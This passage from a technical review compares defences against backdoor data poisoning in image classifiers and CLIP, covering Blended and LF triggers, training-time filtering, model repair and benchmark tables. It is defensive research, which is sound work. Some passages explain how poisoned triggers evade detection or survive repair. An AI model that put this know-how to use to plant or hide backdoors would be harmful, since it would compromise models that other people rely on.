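Each score is an average over six triggers, and only one of them, a large Hello Kitty, spans the whole image. Since no F1 can exceed 100%, the averages put a lower limit on its score. For CIFAR-10 at a blend ratio of 0.2, the six scores add up to about 581, so the large Hello Kitty must have scored at least 81%. That is a good result for a method designed around small triggers. Part of a large trigger may be enough to identify it. For Tiny ImageNet at a ratio of 0.1, the average is low enough that the large Hello Kitty could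 have scored zero.

The defence did much worse when the attacker poisoned every class by relabelling some of its images as the next class. Its average F1 against blended patches was 73.31% on CIFAR-10 and 17.23% on Tiny ImageNet. SCAn scored close to zero on both datasets.

LF should also be difficult to detect in the variance step. LF and SIG each add a fixed pattern to images instead of blending it in. Adding the same pattern to every image shifts a pixel's values but leaves their variance unchanged, apart from the effects of rescaling.

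A detector with a high F1 may still not stop an attack. If its precision and recall are both 96.85%, it misses about 160 of 5,000 poisoned images, and Blended can work on more than half of triggered images with only 50 poisoned images in the training set. The poisoned images that a detector misses may be less effective than average, but Aseervatham and colleagues don't report the ASR of a model trained on the cleaned data.

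### Unlearning what the model learns first

Defences that act during training can tolerate some mistakes in screening. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes these defences as dividing the data into a clean pool and a polluted pool, then treating the two differently.

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), from 2021, uses the fact that models often learn poisoned images before ordinary ones. To widen the gap, it changes the training loss $L$ in the early passes:

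$$L_{\text{ABL}} = \text{sign}(L - \gamma) \cdot L$$

Training lowers an image's loss as usual when it is above the threshold $\gamma$, and raises it when it is below. The loss of ordinary images tends to stay near the threshold, while the shared trigger keeps lowering the loss of the poisoned images.

In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, the early stage lasted 20 passes through the data, with $\gamma$ set to 0.5. ABL then isolated the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trained on the rest. Finally, it made five passes over the isolated images, changing the weights to raise their loss, which was meant to remove the link the model had learned between trigger and target.

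ABL isolates 1% of the training images, which is 500 on CIFAR-10. At 5% poisoning there are 2,500 poisoned images, so at least 2,000 stay in the training data and the model can still learn the backdoor. Success therefore depends on the last stage, when the model unlearns the isolated images, and on those images being poisoned. If they are clean, the model unlearns something useful. This always happens when the dataset has no poison. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 83.42% with ABL and 94.64% with ordinary training. On unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet, it was 37.46% with ABL and 62.22% with ordinary training. Gao and colleagues point out that ABL also fixes its selection early, so it can't correct a mistake later.

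### Learning features without labels

Decoupled training, known as DBD and published in 2022, tries to prevent the false labels from shaping the network in the first place:

1. The network learns visual features from the images alone, without labels. A triggered dog should end up close to other dogs, because nothing tells the network that it is an "airplane".
2. The defender freezes these features and uses the labels to train only the final layer.
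3. The images whose labels fit the features best keep their labels. The others lose theirs, and the whole network trains on both sets.

Zhao and Wressnegger used 1,000 passes for the first step, 10 for the second and 200 for the third. On CIFAR-10, this took about 12 times as long as ordinary training. On Tiny ImageNet, it took more than five days instead of about nine hours.

The second step is vulnerable because it trains the final layer on every false label. Gao and colleagues warn that this can plant the backdoor in that layer. The network can still learn to detect the trigger without labels, since a pattern that covers thousands of images is a visual feature like any other. If the network represents the pattern clearly, the final layer can connect it to the target class.

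CBD (2023) first trains a network on the poisoned data for only a few passes, so that it learns mainly the backdoor. It then trains a second network and pushes its internal features to be statistically independent of the first network's. The length of the first stage is critical. Zhao and Wressnegger tried three, five and eight passes and kept the result with the highest clean accuracy, which a defender could do without knowing the trigger.

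### Training on uncertain images

Zhao and Wressnegger's own method, published in July 2026, is called Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection (ABCS). A coreset is a small part of a dataset that can train a model almost as well as the whole. ABCS selects images that the model remains unsure about, on the grounds that it quickly becomes sure about poisoned ones. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

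Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. If the model gives 99% to "airplane" and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, the entropy is about 0.08. If it gives 60% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", the entropy is 0.67.

A single entropy measurement is unreliable because, late in training, the model is confident about most images. ABCS therefore rescales the entropy values in each pass to run from 0 to 1, then adds up each image's values over 40 passes. During these passes, it also trains the model to make less confident predictions on the uncertain images, which keeps their entropy high. It then discards the images with low totals and trains a model from scratch on the rest.

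ABCS discards many easy clean images along with the poisoned ones, but those clean images contribute little to accuracy. On CIFAR-10 under the LF attack, it kept about 55% of the images, and only 0.19% of those (roughly 50) were poisoned.

The table gives the average ASR after each defence, with the standard deviation across runs. The poisoning ratio was 5%. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results come from five runs with ResNet18, and the Tiny ImageNet results from three runs with ResNet34. The Blended attack used a Hello Kitty pattern at a blend ratio of 0.1, except on Tiny ImageNet, where the pattern was noise. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of at least 95% on CIFAR-10 and above 99% on GTSRB.

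| Attack | Dataset | ABL | DBD | CBD | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF | GTSRB | 84.62% ± 32.42 | 27.45% ± 9.53 | 77.44% ± 37.29 | 1.52% ± 1.69 |
| LF | CIFAR-10 | 41.42% ± 51.18 | 96.69% ± 1.93 | 69.37% ± 27.15 | 3.04% ± 0.55 |
| LF | Tiny ImageNet | 0.00% ± 0.00 | 96.04% ± 0.75 | 7.95% ± 5.18 | 0.18% ± 0.15 |
| Blended | GTSRB | 94.96% ± 7.21 | 99.74% ± 0.38 | 97.42% ± 2.20 | 0.40% ± 0.37 |
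| Blended | CIFAR-10 | 34.98% ± 38.17 | 7.25% ± 3.20 | 47.21% ± 27.66 | 0.77% ± 0.08 |
| Blended | Tiny ImageNet | 0.00% ± 0.00 | 99.87% ± 0.21 | 16.51% ± 22.55 | 0.18% ± 0.05 |
| Adaptive-Blend | GTSRB | 0.22% ± 0.22 | 80.29% ± 18.00 | 91.03% ± 2.03 | 7.94% ± 1.59 |
| Adaptive-Blend | CIFAR-10 | 62.35% ± 9.65 | 6.06% ± 1.59 | 60.36% ± 7.91 | 5.71% ± 1.59 |

The averages for ABL are misleading because its results vary so much between runs. For LF on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is 51 points, which is close to the largest possible for five percentages that average 41%. Two runs with an ASR of about 97% and three of about 4% would fit these figures. On GTSRB, four runs near 99% and one near 27% would fit. Whether ABL catches the backdoor seems to depend on chance in training, and a defender who trains once and doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it worked.

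ABL's perfect scores on Tiny ImageNet are only a limited success, because clean accuracy under the LF attack fell from 61.40% to 38.59%. The DER was still 87.51.

DBD stopped Blended on CIFAR-10 but had no effect on GTSRB or Tiny ImageNet, possibly because poisoned images outnumber clean ones in the target class on those two datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, the target class contains 5,000 triggered images and 500 clean ones, so the final layer is trained mostly on triggered images for that label. On CIFAR-10, clean images are still the majority of the target class, airplane. The LF results don't fit this explanation, because DBD worked much better against LF on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10.

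Newer defences were also weak against LF. Harvey, from 2025, deliberately trains a backdoored model to help sort the images. It left an average ASR on GTSRB of 0.05% for Blended but 99.83% for LF.

ABCS was the only one of the six training defences in the comparison to keep LF's attack success rate below 5% on all three datasets, and it did so with little loss of accuracy. On GTSRB with LF, clean accuracy was 97.91% with ABCS, compared with 97.93% without a defence, 86.58% with ABL, 92.32% with DBD and 74.79% with CBD. Zhao and Wressnegger ran the older defences mostly with fixed settings, although ABL is sensitive to $\gamma$, so tuning might have improved ABL's results if the defender knew the trigger.

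They also tried to defeat their own method. When the attacker added the LF trigger to the images with the highest cumulative entropy, the ASR after ABCS rose from 3.04% to 8.20% on CIFAR-10. Giving half of the poisoned images random labels, so that the model's predictions for them would stay uncertain, raised it to 23.99% but also weakened the attack, whose ASR without a defence was only 71.36%. At 1% poisoning, the ASR after ABCS stayed below 5%, but the model learned the backdoor more slowly, which narrowed the gap that the method relies on. Attacks with only 50 poisoned images would be a harder test.

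A few trusted clean images may also help separate poisoned images from clean ones. Gao and colleagues' defence, ASD, divides the training data into a clean pool and a polluted pool, starting the clean pool with ten trusted images per class and updating both pools throughout training. Difficult clean images can have losses as high as poisoned ones, so ASD trains a temporary copy of the model on all the data for one pass. This sharply reduces the loss on poisoned images but has less effect on difficult clean ones. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests on CIFAR-10, ASD reduced the ASR to 5.66% for LF and 5.50% for Blended, but only to 34.84% for Adaptive-Blend.

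### A decoy shortcut

ABCS tries to keep poisoned images out of the final training set. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (August 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues leave them in, but attach a small side branch to the network to learn the backdoor in place of the main network. The branch runs directly from the image to the final classifier. It is too shallow to learn ordinary objects well but deep enough to learn most triggers, and they delete it after training.

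The side branch learns the backdoor faster than the main network only in the first few passes. With no further measures, the main network also learned Blended, and the ASR was 98.46% after the branch was removed. Zhu and colleagues therefore added training terms that push the branches to use different features and make different predictions. The terms also discourage each branch from moving towards what the other has learned. For Blended, the term for different predictions was essential. The ASR was 0.01% or less with every combination they tested that included it, and above 97% with every one that didn't.

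The side branch can also pick up easy clean images, which the main network would then fail to learn. To prevent this, the method gives more weight to the less certain branch:

$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{H_{\text{main}}}{H_{\text{main}} + H_{\text{side}}}$$

If an image has an entropy of 0.1 in the side branch and 0.9 in the main network, the main network gets 90% of the training weight and has to learn that image too.

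The main result is for CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1, a small 16-layer network, at 10% poisoning. Blended's ASR fell from 98.63% to 0.01%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.30% to 89.06%. Training took about 27% longer than usual. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the ASR fell from 99.52% to 0.00%, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

Older defences also did fairly well against Blended in the WRN-16-1 test, with an ASR of 16.23% for ABL, 5.12% for DBD and 1.96% for CBD. CBD's figure is far below the 47.21% that Zhao and Wressnegger measured on the same dataset. The poisoning ratio was twice as high in the WRN-16-1 test, which can make poisoned images easier to isolate, but the two tests also used different networks.

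An ASR of 0.01% is too low for a model that simply ignores the trigger. With 89% accuracy and evenly spread errors, such a model would misclassify about 1.2% of non-airplanes as airplanes. The defended network did so for only about one in 9,000 triggered images, so it probably still detects the trigger and has learned to avoid the target class when the trigger is present. One of Zhu and colleagues' examples supports this. For a training image with a BadNets trigger and "airplane" as the target, the main network predicted another wrong label, "ship", with near certainty. They don't report robust accuracy, so it isn't clear how often the network classifies triggered images correctly.

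The side effects may also fall mainly on the target class. On CIFAR-10, the defended network recognised 84.40% of ordinary images of airplanes, the target class, compared with 90.80% for a network trained on clean data. No other class lost more than three points.

The defence also depends on its settings. On GTSRB, the term for different answers had to start at twice its CIFAR-10 strength, and the defence failed at lower values. Changing the size of the side branch made no difference against Blended, but against WaNet both a smaller and a larger branch left the ASR above 80%.

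Zhu and colleagues didn't test LF. The closest attacks they tested were SIG, which uses a wave as its trigger, and DUBA, which hides its trigger in both pixels and frequencies. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the defence reduced SIG's ASR from 64.79% to 0.00% and DUBA's from 95.86% to 0.77%, but it also lowered the DUBA model's clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

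## Detecting and repairing a trained model

Someone who downloads a trained classifier usually can't see its training images, so they can't screen them. They have the model's weights and perhaps a small set of clean images. Repair studies often set its size at 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender has to decide whether the model contains a backdoor and, if so, remove it without losing much clean accuracy. Many methods skip detection and repair every model.

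The best-known methods each rely on an assumption about how backdoors work, and a trigger that covers the whole image can break it.

### Rebuilding the trigger

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. It treats every class in turn as a possible target:

1. For a class $c$, the defender searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that together make the model assign clean images to $c$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the photograph the pattern replaces.
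2. The search favours small masks, so it looks for the least visible change that still works.
3. The defender compares the masks for all classes. If one is much smaller than the rest, the defender flags the model and takes that class as the target.
4. To repair the model, the defender pastes the reconstructed trigger onto clean images, keeps the correct labels and trains the model on them. Researchers call this unlearning.

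The first two steps solve this problem:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_i L\big(f((1-m)\,x_i + m\,p),\; c\big) + \lambda \sum |m|$$

The first term is small when the altered images go to class $c$, and the second is small when the mask is.

Neural Cleanse's formula can describe a blended trigger exactly, with a mask of 0.2 at every pixel and Hello Kitty as the pattern. On a 32×32 image, that mask adds up to about 205, compared with 9 for an opaque 3×3 patch. If an ordinary class needs a mask of about 60, the patch stands out as far too small, while the cartoon's mask is larger than normal. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, so its best chance against Blended is that a fragment of the cartoon is enough to activate the backdoor. The smooth trigger, LF, also covers the whole image, and a mask can only approximate it because the attacker adds the trigger to the image and rescales the result.

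### Repairing without a trigger

In fine-pruning, introduced in 2018, the defender runs clean images through the network, ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activation, and removes the least active ones until accuracy starts to fall. Further training on clean images then restores the lost accuracy. The method relies on the backdoor having its own neurons, which stay inactive until the trigger appears. This may well be true of a corner patch. But a cartoon or a smooth shadow contains outlines and shading like those in any photograph, so the network may detect it with neurons that are also active on clean images, and fine-pruning would not remove those.

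Neural attention distillation (NAD), from 2021, uses two copies of the poisoned model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean images. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same images while also matching the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image each layer responds most strongly. NAD depends on fine-tuning having already weakened the backdoor in the teacher. It is also better suited to triggers that draw attention to one place, such as a patch in a corner, than to patterns spread evenly over the image, which create no hot spot for the teacher to correct.

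Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), also from 2021, looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive to disturbance. The defender disturbs the neurons in whatever way most increases the loss on clean images, while training a mask that gives each neuron a value between 0 and 1. Neurons that easily cause errors when disturbed get low values, and the defender removes them. ANP assumes that the backdoor depends on a limited number of these sensitive neurons and that the model can do without them. If a whole-image trigger relies on the same neurons as ordinary objects, the defender cannot remove the backdoor without losing accuracy.

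I-BAU sets up a contest between a perturbation and the model:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le C} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\; y_i\big)$$

The inner step searches for one perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image. The outer step changes the weights $\theta$ so that the model classifies the perturbed images correctly. The "I" in I-BAU refers to the implicit hypergradient, which accounts for how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU doesn't need to test each class separately or look for a small trigger area, but it assumes that the trigger behaves like a small, fixed addition to the image. The change made by a blended trigger depends on the photograph, and the LF attack doesn't limit the size of its pattern, so the inner search may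 find some other weakness and leave the trigger untouched.

### Blended and LF in the same test

In 2024 Lin and colleagues applied these methods to both attacks, using PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a 10% poisoning ratio and mostly the default settings of BackdoorBench. The table also includes plain fine-tuning and three other methods. CLP removes channels whose weights could amplify small changes in their input, and needs no images. RNP trains the model to misclassify clean images, then learns which neurons to remove while restoring its accuracy on them. Lin and colleagues developed TSBD.

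| Defence | Blended: clean accuracy | Blended: ASR | LF: clean accuracy | LF: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.47% | 99.92% | 93.19% | 99.28% |
| Fine-tuning | 92.78% | 96.11% | 92.37% | 78.44% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.17% | 99.26% | 92.90% | 98.97% |
| NAD | 92.17% | 97.69% | 92.37% | 47.83% |
| Neural Cleanse | 93.47% | 99.92% | 91.62% | 1.41% |
| ANP | 93.00% | 84.90% | 92.83% | 54.99% |
| CLP | 91.32% | 99.74% | 92.84% | 99.18% |
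| I-BAU | 87.00% | 50.53% | 84.36% | 44.96% |
| RNP | 88.76% | 79.74% | 88.43% | 7.02% |
| TSBD | 91.61% | 2.61% | 91.20% | 2.64% |

Five of the nine defences left Blended's ASR above 96%. Fine-pruning barely weakened either trigger, as one would expect if neither relies on dedicated neurons.

NAD's results fit the idea that it can only be as good as its teacher. Fine-tuning left Blended almost intact, with an ASR of 96.11%, so a teacher made by fine-tuning would still have a working backdoor to pass on. Against LF, where fine-tuning did somewhat better, NAD halved the ASR. In BackdoorBench's own tests at 5% poisoning, Wu and colleagues found that NAD could reduce Blended's ASR only if the student matched the teacher very closely, but that putting too much weight on this matching severely damaged clean accuracy.

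I-BAU did better against Blended than the other older methods, but the backdoor still worked on half of the triggered images and clean accuracy fell by more than six points. Against LF, clean accuracy fell by almost nine points and the ASR was 44.96%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR after I-BAU was 91.90% for Blended and 85.32% for LF. I-BAU also failed there against BadNets, so the whole-image triggers can't be the only problem. Lin and colleagues suggest that I-BAU's adversarial training breaks down when there are many classes.

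LF was easier to remove than Blended under eight of the nine defences, and the ninth, TSBD, performed almost the same against both. LF's smooth trigger is hidden from a frequency detector, but its smoothness doesn't seem to protect the backdoor once a model has learned it.

The choice of network also matters. On VGG19-BN, ANP reduced Blended's ASR to 4.77%, with clean accuracy at 89.19%. The LF attack failed on this network even before any defence, with an ASR of only 13.83%. The model's clean accuracy was 83.28%, far below the 92.09% that Wu and colleagues report for an unpoisoned VGG19-BN. Low ASRs for LF after repair on this network are therefore little evidence of how well the defences work.

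### Why Neural Cleanse removed LF but not Blended

Neural Cleanse reduced LF's attack success rate to 1.41% but had no effect on Blended. The LF result is unexpected if Neural Cleanse depends on a small trigger, because it should then fail against smooth ones. Considering the detection and repair steps separately helps explain these results.

The Blended model's clean accuracy and ASR were exactly the same before and after Neural Cleanse. Any further training would have changed at least one of these figures slightly, so most likely the detection step found no suspicious class and the repair never ran. The figures for SIG, the clean-label wave attack, also stayed the same, at 84.48% clean accuracy and 98.27% ASR. For LF, clean accuracy fell by 1.57 points, so the repair evidently ran.

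The table compares Neural Cleanse with plain fine-tuning in all of Lin and colleagues' tests of the two attacks, except the failed LF attack on VGG19-BN. The poisoning ratio was always 10%, and the network was PreAct-ResNet18 unless the table lists another.

| Attack | Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, Neural Cleanse | Change in clean accuracy, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
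| Blended | CIFAR-10 | 99.92% | 96.11% | 99.92% | none |
| Blended | CIFAR-10, VGG19-BN | 99.50% | 86.82% | 83.33% | −1.84 points |
| Blended | GTSRB | 99.99% | 100.00% | 8.03% | −0.82 points |
| Blended | Tiny ImageNet | 99.71% | 97.73% | 93.21% | −3.48 points |
| LF | CIFAR-10 | 99.28% | 78.44% | 1.41% | −1.57 points |
| LF | GTSRB | 99.57% | 79.98% | 1.34% | +0.04 points |
| LF | Tiny ImageNet | 98.57% | 94.87% | 85.56% | −2.98 points |

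In six of the seven cases the model changed, so Neural Cleanse must have flagged it. In three of these, the ASR fell below 10%, far lower than fine-tuning could bring it. The reconstructed patterns must have been similar enough to the real triggers for the model to unlearn both. Perhaps a small smooth blob was enough to activate the LF backdoor. In the other three cases, the ASR stayed within ten points of the fine-tuning result, possibly because the detection step flagged the wrong class. The repair would then amount to little more than fine-tuning. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so there are many chances for a non-target class to have an unusually small mask.

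The 1.41% therefore shows that unlearning a reconstructed pattern can remove a smooth trigger. It doesn't show that the reconstruction looked like the smooth trigger, or that Neural Cleanse reliably flags such models. FTrojan, LFBA and the low-pass attack all evaded its detection step in their designers' tests, so a defender who relied on that step would leave those models unrepaired.

### When more poison makes repair easier

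In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, Blended's low DERs on all four standard datasets came from models trained with 5% of the data poisoned. Most defences also scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images.

Some defences, including fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse, can work better when the attacker poisons more images. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after each of these defences tended to rise with the poisoning ratio at first and then fall sharply.

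To find out why backdoors can survive fine-tuning at lower poisoning rates, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models poisoned with the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, one at a rate of 5% and one at 10%. Fine-tuning changed the neurons' responses to triggered images much more in the 10% model. Before fine-tuning, the 5% model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% for the 10% model. A model with so few errors has a very low loss, so further training on the same images barely changes its weights, and the backdoor survives. The 10% model made more errors, so fine-tuning changed its weights more and damaged the backdoor.

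This example is a special case, though. As with SIG, a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of the training images leaves the model with no ordinary airplanes to learn from. A model that recognised 99% of the other images but only 30% of ordinary airplanes would have about 92% accuracy overall. Fine-tuning would then have to teach the model to recognise an entire class without the trigger, which it doesn't have to do with Blended or LF.

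Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results allow a broader check because they cover eight attacks at 10% poisoning. Four of the poisoned models had a clean accuracy below 92%, and after fine-tuning, all four had an ASR of 17.10% or lower. The other four were more accurate, and three of them, including the Blended and LF models, kept an ASR above 74%. The exception was the model poisoned with Trojan, a patch attack, whose ASR fell to 5.99%. This pattern supports Wu and colleagues' explanation, although the accuracies were measured on test images rather than the images used for fine-tuning. Blended may be hard to remove partly because it reduces the model's clean accuracy so little.

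### Setting weights to zero

Fine-tuning fails when the weights don't move far enough. TSBD, which did well against both triggers in the 2024 comparison, first removes the weights that seem to carry the backdoor:

1. The defender takes a copy of the model and trains it backwards on clean images, raising the loss until clean accuracy is down to 10%.
2. For each neuron, the defender adds up how much its weights changed, and picks the 15% of neurons that changed most.
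3. Among the weights of those neurons, the defender sets the 70% that changed most to zero in the original model.
4. The defender fine-tunes the result on clean images, with a penalty on large gradients.

To explain why forgetting clean images reveals the backdoor, Lin and colleagues also made poisoned models forget triggered images, which a real defender couldn't do. Largely the same neurons changed in both cases. They suggest that neurons involved in the backdoor have unusually high activations, which makes them easily affected by any change. In their example, the highest average activation in the last convolutional layer was 1.71 in a poisoned model and 0.57 in a clean one.

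On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, a version of the third step tuned for a very low ASR brought it almost to zero for both Blended and LF, but clean accuracy dropped to about 82%. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored accuracy to above 91%, but the ASR rose to 6.39% for Blended and 5.57% for LF. This fine-tuning used no triggered images, so the network must have kept traces of the backdoor that training on clean images could partly revive. The penalty on large gradients limited the rise to 2.61% and 2.64%.

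This balance depends on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. At a hundredth of the default rate, the final ASR was 29.33% for Blended and 37.03% for LF. At ten times the default, the backdoors stayed weak but clean accuracy fell below 80%. A defender can detect the lost accuracy by testing clean images, but can't detect the remaining backdoor this way without the trigger. TSBD was also less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training images, possibly because the backdoor neurons then stand out less.

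### Searching inside the network

Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the pixels, so it is poorly suited to finding a trigger that covers the whole image. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) instead search for changes in the activations of the last hidden layer. Whatever a trigger looks like, it has to shift these activations far enough for the final classifier to choose the target class.

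For each class $k$, the defender looks for the shortest shift $s_k$ that would send every clean image to that class:

$$\min_{s_k} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_k \rVert^2 \quad \text{where} \quad (w_k - w_j) \cdot (h_i + s_k) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for image $i$, and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the final layer's weights for classes $k$ and $j$. The condition requires class $k$ to score at least as high as every other class on every image. Software can solve this standard type of optimisation problem exactly, whereas a search over pixels can end at a poor solution.

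Poisoned training tends to make images from all other classes easy to move into the target class, so the shift in activations needed to move them should be unusually short. The defender measures how many standard deviations the length of each class's shift is from the average, and suspects a class whose shift is far shorter. To repair the model, the defender adds the suspicious shift to the activations of clean images and trains the model to still label them correctly.

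Iwahana and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18 at 10% poisoning. For models poisoned with Blended, the true target class always had the shortest shift:

| Dataset | Blended: target class | Blended: next shortest | Shortest in an unpoisoned model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.60 | −0.47 | −1.48 | −2.0 |
| GTSRB | −2.99 | −1.25 | −1.52 | −2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −5.36 | −2.61 | −2.45 | −3.5 |

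The separation is clear in every case. The scores aren't directly comparable between datasets, because with ten classes a single outlier can't score below −3 on this measure, however short its shift. On Tiny ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 threshold would have flagged an unpoisoned model. A defender therefore has to choose a threshold for each dataset, preferably using models known to be clean.

The method doesn't assume a small trigger, but it does assume that the same shift in activations works for all images and that the model has only one target class. Iwahana and colleagues leave models with several target classes to future work. They also didn't test the method on LF, so we can't be sure it detects this attack. There is no obvious reason it would fail, since a smooth pattern has to shift the activations just as a cartoon does.

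### Repair results that don't agree

The 2025 study repeats five of the defences from 2024 against the same attack and at the same poisoning ratio. In both studies, the defender had clean images equal to 5% of the training set, except that Lin and colleagues used 0.5% for RNP, which had defended poorly with 5%. The 2024 study used PreAct-ResNet18, and the 2025 study used the similar ResNet-18. The table gives Blended's ASR after each defence.

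| Defence | CIFAR-10, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 2025 | GTSRB, 2024 | GTSRB, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 99.26% | 13.96% | 100.00% | 97.84% |
| CLP | 99.74% | 30.46% | 100.00% | 99.41% |
| ANP | 84.90% | 91.12% | 99.82% | 96.87% |
| RNP | 79.74% | 89.07% | 99.64% | 83.75% |
| TSBD | 2.61% | 3.66% | 5.94% | 78.62% |
| FT-SAM | not tested | 4.50% | not tested | 60.78% |
| SAU | not tested | 0.84% | not tested | 0.40% |
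| Iwahana and colleagues | not tested | 1.69% | not tested | 7.06% |

Fine-pruning left Blended almost untouched on CIFAR-10 in a 2024 study but removed most of it in a 2025 study. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where the attack success rate after fine-pruning was 95.94% in 2024 and 0.43% in 2025. On GTSRB, fine-pruning failed in both studies. The results could depend on how many neurons the defender removes, how hard the model is trained afterwards, or differences between the attacked models, so a single result does not show how well fine-pruning works in general.

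Later tests didn't reproduce TSBD's strong results either. On GTSRB, Blended's ASR after TSBD was 5.94% in the designers' tests and 78.62% in the later ones. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the 2025 study reports a clean accuracy of 29.22% and an ASR of 91.38% after TSBD, so the repair badly damaged the model without removing the backdoor. Lin and colleagues had reported 90.72% and 1.31%. Researchers usually know the best settings for their own method, which may explain some of the difference and is a reason to give more weight to independent tests.

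By that standard, SAU has the best evidence against Blended. Like I-BAU, it treats triggers as a kind of adversarial perturbation, creates such perturbations from clean images and trains the model to resist them. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, SAU beat their own method against Blended on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, although it left slightly lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 (90.65%, compared with 91.84% for their method). With the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, SAU reduced Blended's ASR from 99.59% to 1.36%, compared with 3.10% for their method. Their method did better on Tiny ImageNet, where ASR was 0.01%, compared with 6.77% for SAU.

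A defence's result on one dataset is a poor predictor of its result on another. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model towards weights where small changes hardly affect the loss, removed Blended on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy, but on GTSRB the model still assigned more than half of the triggered images to the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, FT-SAM left an ASR of only 0.17%, and seven of the nine methods in the 2025 study had their lowest ASR against Blended on that dataset.

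### Blended triggers in CLIP

Repair matters even more for CLIP. It learns from image-caption pairs collected on the web, which makes poisoning fairly easy, and retraining it from scratch is too expensive for most users.

*Perturb and Recover*, from December 2024, found that existing cleaning methods for CLIP were ineffective against simple structured triggers, including blended stripes and triangles. Testing these methods only on the usual noise version of Blended might have overstated their effectiveness. The paper's method fine-tunes the model to move its internal representations away from those of the poisoned model, while training on clean image-caption pairs keeps it useful. It removed most of the backdoor's effect across several image encoders and worked with synthetic pairs when no real ones were available.

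### Other patterns after a successful repair

These results all measure the ASR of the attacker's original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this is too narrow. A network compresses a large image into a much shorter list of activations, so many different images can produce the same activations. If poisoned training creates a region of activations that leads to the target class, the original trigger is only one way to reach it. A repair might stop that trigger from reaching the region without removing the region.

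A March 2026 test used models that had started from ImageNet weights and then trained on poisoned data. One of the defences tested was BAN (2024), which builds on the same idea as ANP. When a defender disturbs the neurons of a poisoned model, its errors tend to fall in the target class, while a clean model's errors spread across classes. BAN fine-tunes the model under such disturbances until it no longer favours the target class.

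On CIFAR-10, BAN lowered the ASR of the original triggers to between 8% and 21%, with Blended at 9.44%. Abad and colleagues report a rate of about 10% for unpoisoned models on this dataset, which suggests that they left images of the target class in the test. At 9.44%, then, the cartoon or noise pattern no longer had any measurable effect. But patterns that looked different from the original triggers still sent between 74% and 87% of images to the target class (87.48% for Blended). The results for NAD were similar, with 7% to 10% for the original triggers and 63% to 85% for other patterns.

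Even a defender who knew the exact trigger didn't do much better. Abad and colleagues added the original trigger to clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the poisoned models on them. This is the repair step of Neural Cleanse with a perfectly reconstructed trigger. For the fixed triggers, including Blended, it brought the ASR close to chance and largely preserved clean accuracy, but other patterns often remained highly effective. When the researchers trained the models on some of those patterns instead, the ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed above 95% for Blended, BadNets and WaNet.

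It is less certain that these patterns use what is left of the backdoor. They are computed separately for each image and may change a pixel by up to 32 levels out of 255. Ordinary models are also vulnerable to such changes. In the 2024 study of positive triggers, perturbations of at most 8 levels sent 75.52% of images to the target class on an unpoisoned PreAct-ResNet18. A rate of 74% to 87% with four times that limit could therefore be close to what an unpoisoned model would show. Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on unpoisoned models and found no effect, but their main results do not include the same test for the other patterns. They argue that the patterns move the activations in the same direction as the original trigger. This is good evidence that the patterns use the backdoor in a poisoned model before repair, but any model's activations have to move towards the target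 class in some way for it to assign an image to that class.

A low ASR after repair therefore shows only that the model has stopped responding to one pattern. To check whether it still responds to others, a tester would need to try them on both the repaired model and an unpoisoned model with the same architecture and similar accuracy. Only the difference between the two models' ASRs would count as evidence of a remaining backdoor.

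## Screening and filtering images at test time

Repairing a model requires access to its weights. Someone who sends photographs to a classifier over the internet doesn't have that access and can only screen or filter the photographs. Screening tests each image and rejects the suspicious ones, as Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector does, but it also rejects some clean images by mistake. Filtering alters every image in the hope of destroying any trigger before the model sees it, which can lower accuracy on all clean images.

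### Overlaying other images

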